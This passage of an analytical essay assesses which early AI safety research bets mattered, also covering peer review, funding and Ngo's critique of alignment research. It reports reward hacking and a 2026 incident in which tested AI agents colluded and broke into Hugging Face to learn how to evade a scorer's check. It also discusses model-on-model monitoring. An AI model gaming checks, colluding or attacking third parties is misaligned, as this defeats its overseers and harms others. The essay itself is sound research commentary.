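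The funder also did strategic research, including reports on when transformative AI might arrive. The post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* invited readers to challenge the claim that mistaken forecasts had controlled its grants. A commenter with some inside knowledge recalled that one report gave a median of about 30 years. The commenter didn't think the forecasts had made much difference to the funder's technical research grants, and said the funder had published the reports to improve public discussion. If this is right, the forecasts did little to help the funder choose technical grants, however accurate they were. But this is one person's recollection, and others may have made better use of the reports.

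More recent totals don't separate strategic work from other work. In late 2025, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reported that Coefficient Giving, which is Transformer's main funder, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to transformative AI. Coefficient's governance programme doesn't separate out strategic work either.

### Publishing outside peer review

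Transformer mainly discussed the field's habit of publishing outside peer review, and whether this weakens its quality control. Safety researchers often say that review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some hand the job to ChatGPT. Researchers in the rest of machine learning also put papers online before anyone has reviewed them.

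AI safety researchers are unusual in publishing some findings mainly on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Discussion there is quick and detailed, but many of the participants know one another and share assumptions. In 2023 David Krueger listed the reasons that researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding the usual machine learning venues. They said everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. The first reason is the most worrying, because outsiders are more likely to notice a mistake that all the insiders make. For example, academic researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of AI models keep rediscovering existing methods.

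Some research at AI companies never reaches outside reviewers. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything unflattering. Another former employee, a researcher, said it was much easier to publish claims about how good AI would be than about its dangers. Peer review can't correct this, because reviewers see only the papers a company releases.

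Ngo thinks academic standards have done more harm than good to the search for deep ideas, because researchers who have to defend every paper separately tend to choose problems on which they can prove something. His example is reinforcement learning theorists, who until recently worked almost entirely on unrealistically simple settings. He also notes that Newton and Darwin developed their ideas in books and letters. These cases show that great science can happen without peer review, but they leave out everyone who worked without it and was wrong. Ngo himself thinks that people on LessWrong often treated informal arguments about AI risk as more decisive than they were.

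Neither Ngo nor Transformer compares the number of errors in reviewed and unreviewed safety research, so the size of the problem is unknown. The MIRI grants do show that when a field does without review, funders have to arrange their own. Open Philanthropy had trouble judging MIRI's technical work and had to recruit its own experts, which a small donor could hardly afford. One expert's enthusiastic review then helped MIRI get a $3.75 million grant. A few months before that grant, participants in the open discussion of Dewey's post had pointed out that the funder's advisers all leaned towards machine learning, a problem that a review of MIRI's papers would have missed.

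The worry about quality control is strongest for experiments. A competent outsider could spot in an afternoon many of the faults that Summerfield and colleagues found in studies of scheming, such as missing control conditions. A bad review of early theory is less informative, because Boudreau and colleagues found that experts mark down the most novel proposals. A funder could pay two specialists from outside the field to check each important experiment and publish their comments within a few weeks. This would cost little compared with the grant and avoid most of the delay that Hobbhahn objects to.

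## Which early AI safety bets turned out to matter

Nobody can tell whether MIRI's highly reliable agent design would have helped, because MIRI closed the programme before it matured. Five other early bets had at least partial results by 2026, which gives some evidence on whether a funder could have picked the right problems in advance. In 2016 researchers bet that AI systems would learn to cheat on the goals people set them, and in 2017 that people could train AI systems by judging their behaviour. Others bet that they could work out what happens inside a neural network. Strategists bet on how abruptly AI would advance and on whether companies would keep voluntary safety promises.

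### Systems that cheat on their goals

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with five colleagues in 2016. One of the five problems they described was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. They imagined a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, so it switches off its vision.

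The robot was imaginary, but the fault was easy to demonstrate in a real program. Later that year, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it collected points by circling through the same targets without finishing the race. Nobody could yet show that the fault would matter in a much more capable system.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' motives in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents had worked out answers that the automated scorer would accept, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained those answers. METR concluded that they attacked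 Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. As far as METR knows, OpenAI never ran the check that the agents were trying to evade.

The investigators could read the agents' written reasoning, which is better evidence of motive than the agents' actions alone. But there was so much of it that they used AI tools for much of the analysis, and they describe those tools as often unreliable.

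Amodei and his colleagues identified the right kind of fault, though they didn't foresee hundreds of agents working together against an outside company. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), ten years after their warning, Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, still lists reward hacking among the problems that researchers have not fully solved.

### Training on human judgments

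For the 2017 bet, Paul Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had people watch pairs of short video clips and choose the better one. They trained a model to predict these choices, then used its predictions as the reward for training another system. They used this method to teach a simulated robot the backflip that Krakovna cited. Christiano saw it as a first step towards supervising much more capable systems.

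The early experiments used simulated robots and simple games, so sceptics could reasonably doubt that the method would work on harder tasks. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, admitted he had expected it to fail on chatbots because it "seemed too easy". Christiano has written that by 2017 he expected it to work well with language models.

Christiano was right, and the method became a standard part of building chatbots. Its value for safety is harder to judge. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks the more ambitious forms of supervision that were supposed to follow never really arrived. Companies instead had AI do more and more of the checking.

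Barak is more positive about that change. He thinks alignment has continued to improve even after people could no longer reliably supervise models, because developers can use some models to monitor others. He considers this perhaps the best news on AI safety so far. Such monitoring depends on models not scheming or colluding much, and he wrote four months before the Hugging Face attack, in which agents that were meant to work separately worked together to cheat. The attack makes his assumption less likely to hold, though it doesn't show that a monitoring model would cover for another model.

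### Reading the inside of a network

Supporters of interpretability hoped to explain a neural network's behaviour by tracing the computations inside it. Developers could then look for deceptive aims before a model acted on them. Most machine learning researchers once treated networks as black boxes, so the idea looked speculative. Chris Olah's early work traced small circuits inside networks and showed that researchers could explain at least some of what happens there.

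The bet on interpretability is still unsettled. Lawrence Chan, reviewing the field in *Have we already lost?* (2026), counts it among several ambitious programmes that have not succeeded "in a massive way". Ngo admires the early circuits work but not the typical interpretability paper. Sam Marks, who leads the scalable oversight team at Anthropic, says many interpretability researchers consider their field unhealthy and much of its progress illusory.

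Interpretability was speculative ten years ago, and its largest ambitions still are, but it has produced some real science. Chan also mentions a reason to continue it. Part of the strategy he and others followed in 2024 was to define problems that people couldn't solve yet, so that AI systems could work on them later.

### How abruptly AI would advance

Yudkowsky and Hanson were debating a sudden takeover in 2008, and Christiano took a position between them ten years later. He thought general AI would transform the world, but gradually enough for people to see it coming. He proposed testing this by whether the world economy doubled over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. No one had data on a comparable event, so they had to argue from analogies with evolution and economic growth.

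Ngo thinks events have vindicated Christiano against Yudkowsky's original prediction. METR's measurements also fit a gradual advance. *Have we already lost?* notes that the length of tasks AI systems can complete has grown exponentially at a steady rate, which may recently have increased. But the world economy hasn't yet doubled at either speed, so Christiano's own test remains open. Several researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously the possibility of a more abrupt phase later, in which AI rapidly improves its own software on existing hardware.

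Forecasts of when AGI would arrive had a mixed record too. Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, argued in 2019 that AGI was about six years away. Ngo remembers that almost nobody there agreed except Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder. Leike's date was too early, but progress was much faster than most of his colleagues expected.

This strategic work required few resources and mattered a great deal, because the choice between theory and testing depends partly on how suddenly AI improves. But people also inferred too much from it, since someone who correctly predicts how people will build AI can still be wrong about how to make it safe. Ngo believes they took Christiano's successful forecasts as a reason to trust the research and strategy of OpenAI, where Christiano worked.

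### Promises to stop

Voluntary commitments may have looked like the least speculative of the five bets because they required no scientific discovery and anyone could read the documents. Chan was among those who proposed that companies test their models as they scaled them up, and stop if they found dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023.

As Chan describes the plan in *Have we already lost?*, the commitments were supposed to give developers time to get useful work out of AI systems that were powerful but still controllable, and then to turn that work into technical and policy solutions. People had put the least thought into that last step, and many hoped to improvise.

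By April 2026, Chan thought the commitments were unlikely to hold. Other companies had adopted weaker policies, many of which didn't cover withdrawing a model. He considered it plausible that xAI had already broken its policy, and even Anthropic had substantially loosened its rules. Supporters had been right that companies could write such policies, but they couldn't show in advance that a company would follow its policy once stopping became expensive.

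### Ngo's charge against alignment research

Ngo criticizes the field more broadly in *What just happened*. He argues that alignment researchers set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities, but did so much to advance AI over the past decade that the distinction between the two kinds of research has lost most of its meaning. He calls the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals "pessimization".

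At OpenAI, Amodei pushed to build larger language models, partly because he wanted one strong enough to discuss human values with people. The company later built WebGPT, which could search the internet. Ngo remembers John Schulman, who led the project, describing it as alignment work because a model that can look things up might be more honest. Several safety-minded researchers joined. A member of the team told Ngo that ChatGPT was "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT's launch then drew many billions of dollars into AI.

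DeepMind's leaders paid little attention to early language models. They expected general intelligence to require some kind of body, even if only in a simulated world. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who came from OpenAI, helped change their minds. He started work with Jack Rae on Gopher, the company's first large language model, and led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback. Some colleagues argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning. Ngo doubts that these colleagues were sincere, because alignment researchers at all three leading companies scaled up language models and then trained them with reinforcement learning.

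Anthropic's first paper described training a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Ngo points out that no such assistant existed, so the company had to invent one before aligning it. He sees the same problem in the company's current attempt to automate alignment research, since an AI good at such research will probably be good at improving AI in general.

Many people defended faster progress by pointing to an overhang of unused computing power, which also worried Critch. They argued that using it up early would make later progress slower and safer. Ngo objects that people made this argument about algorithms, investment and public awareness in turn, each time assuming that something else would slow AI down. If AI can soon improve itself on existing hardware, their work may have brought forward the sudden change they feared.

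He doesn't claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world, because he doesn't think anyone can reliably work that out. His main complaint is that people can easily use such arguments to justify whatever brings money, prestige or influence, and that the field rarely challenged powerful people who used them.

### What Ngo would do instead

Ngo would stop using "alignment research" as a rallying cry and would instead support scientific research that aims for deep understanding, done by people who have shown integrity. He is especially interested in using agent foundations to understand and align neural networks.

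Ngo also says researchers should distrust claims that a risky project will do a little good at the margin, as investors should distrust anyone who promises to buy into a bubble and sell just before it bursts. He thinks people should choose work as if many others will copy them. They should also say publicly which beliefs their choice depends on, then admit it when one proves false or explain why the choice no longer depends on it. Ngo thinks that if Amodei had publicly discussed his intention that Anthropic wouldn't advance capabilities, employees and outsiders could have responded when it began advancing them.

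Finally, people should sometimes give up money or power. Ngo originally contrasted those who had done so with Amodei, whom he accused of being unwilling to hold back OpenAI's research on scaling laws (how models improve with size). He withdrew the accusation after readers produced evidence against it, including that OpenAI had delayed publication for about six months. The correction doesn't affect most of his historical account, but it shows how easily outsiders can misjudge motives.

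### Was the work worth its cost?

Marks accepted that his approach was much like Christiano and Leike's, and that he should abandon it if theirs had made things worse. But he thought Ngo had listed the downsides without properly examining the benefits. Today's models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, and they reason in text that people can read. Marks thinks safety research and the choice to build AI from language models both helped bring this about.

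He also thinks alignment research will almost inevitably make AI easier to sell, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. He thought it made sense to start with human feedback, because researchers who skip a simple method can't tell whether a more complicated one adds anything. He did agree that the overhang arguments look weak in retrospect.

Another LessWrong writer, Raemon, used Wei Dai's argument about legible problems against this kind of work. A critic replied that a company may want to fix a fault even if the world would never delay AI because of it.

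In *Have we already lost?*, Chan partly supports Marks. He doesn't think the field has lost, and he writes that improvised methods of alignment and control have worked on more capable systems than some people expected. He adds that models were still bad at acting covertly without much prompting, and that he had seen no deliberate sabotage inside AI companies. Barak also writes that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, though not fast enough for the higher stakes. He says in his title that he drew his graphs from intuition, not data.

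Both accounts came out before the Hugging Face attack, and Marks and Barak work for companies whose record is in question. The attack is a strong reason not to be complacent about current methods, but it doesn't settle whether those methods did more good than harm.

### Hindsight and the missing comparison

Ngo said he had moved somewhat towards thinking that human feedback was a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight. A reader had told him that Yudkowsky, a severe critic of mainstream alignment work, welcomed a follow-up paper on human feedback. Yudkowsky liked that its researchers had predicted their method would break down under too much pressure, and had then measured how much.

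Some arguments were recognizably weak at the time, however. One reader, who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, remembered telling everyone involved that the honesty argument for WebGPT was poor. If that recollection is accurate, OpenAI could have questioned the project without hindsight.

Expert opinion has also changed too quickly to settle which early bets mattered. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent in January 2026. The Hugging Face attack happened six months later, and one of its investigators called it a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

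Judging Ngo's charge requires knowing what would have happened without the safety researchers. One reader argued that Google, Facebook and university laboratories would have continued anyway, with fewer leaders who worried about extinction. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead of human ratings. Ngo doubts this. OpenAI's raters preferred one model trained on feedback to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, replied that the result probably overstates how good the smaller model is, because OpenAI had trained it to please raters.

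Suppose safety research cut the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 15 percent but brought powerful AI forward by two years. Whether the work helped depends on how far other researchers would have cut the risk in those two years, which nobody knows. It did harm if they would have cut the risk to 12 percent, but helped if they would have cut it only to 18 percent.

The choice of examples also affects how good the researchers' predictions look. The bet on reward hacking is now an obvious success, but "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) also listed negative side effects, unsafe exploration, the difficulty of supervising systems without constant human attention, and changes between training and use. Picking the most dramatic success in hindsight makes the researchers look better at prediction than they were, and treating ChatGPT as the typical result of alignment research makes them look worse.

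Some good decisions also go unnoticed, and Jan Kulveit points out that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take. In early 2023, his research group in Prague discussed ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to write out their thoughts. The group kept these ideas private and worked on theory instead, then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. One reader suggested publishing a cryptographic hash of such an idea so that its inventor could later prove they had thought of it. Another replied that showing the idea was good would still take a lot of writing, and perhaps experiments.

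### What a funder could have known

A funder who asked for evidence at the start would have got different answers for each bet:

| Bet | Early evidence that the problem was real | Early evidence that the work would help |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Good, from a simple game | Weak, since nobody had a general cure |
| Human feedback | Good, since people struggle to write down what they want | Good in simple simulations, but with no warning about faster AI |
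| Interpretability | Good, since nobody could explain how networks worked | Some, from small circuits |
| Abruptness of progress | Arguments only | Fair, since the answer would change other plans |
| Company commitments | Good, since companies were competing | Weak, since nobody could test a promise before it became costly |

A demanding funder could therefore have supported work on reward hacking and human feedback quite early, after small experiments. The same funder would probably have refused to pay for work on how abruptly AI would advance, even though that work turned out to be useful. The funder might have found the policy documents reassuring enough to fund the company commitments.

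Early evidence was better at predicting whether a method would work than whether its success would make people safer. Training with human feedback passed its tests, but those tests could not show what companies would do with it. The disagreement between Ngo and Marks shows why this is hard to fix. Marks trusts practical applications to separate real insights from illusory ones, and fears that a funder who relies on argument will fall for intellectual fads. But companies can often sell work that passes a practical test, so a funder who insists on such tests may favour research that speeds up AI.

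The record also supports working on a range of problems, since nobody predicted every bet that mattered and interpretability may still prove useful. But these bets were less independent than they looked. Christiano, Olah and Schulman wrote the 2016 paper with Amodei and two others, so a small group shaped all three technical bets, and much of their work took place inside the same few companies. Chan now thinks Anthropic employs most of the field's safety talent, after adjusting for skill. One reader called this an exaggeration and pointed to the many other safety organisations. If Chan is even roughly right, a mistake in Anthropic's strategy would affect a large part of the field at once.

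Strategic work can also concentrate on one plan. A reader of Chan's essay said that the 2024 plan belonged to one cluster of organisations in Berkeley, and that others had tried to preserve alternatives. A funder could support some of those others, including people who don't hope to work for an AI company.

The funder could also ask the scheming detector team whether it would be glad for every AI developer to have the detector, a question Marks asks about his own research. If a better detector would mainly help developers release models sooner, the team should say so before it takes the money. The team could follow Ngo's advice and write down what would make it stop, such as a company using the detector's results to justify removing other safeguards.
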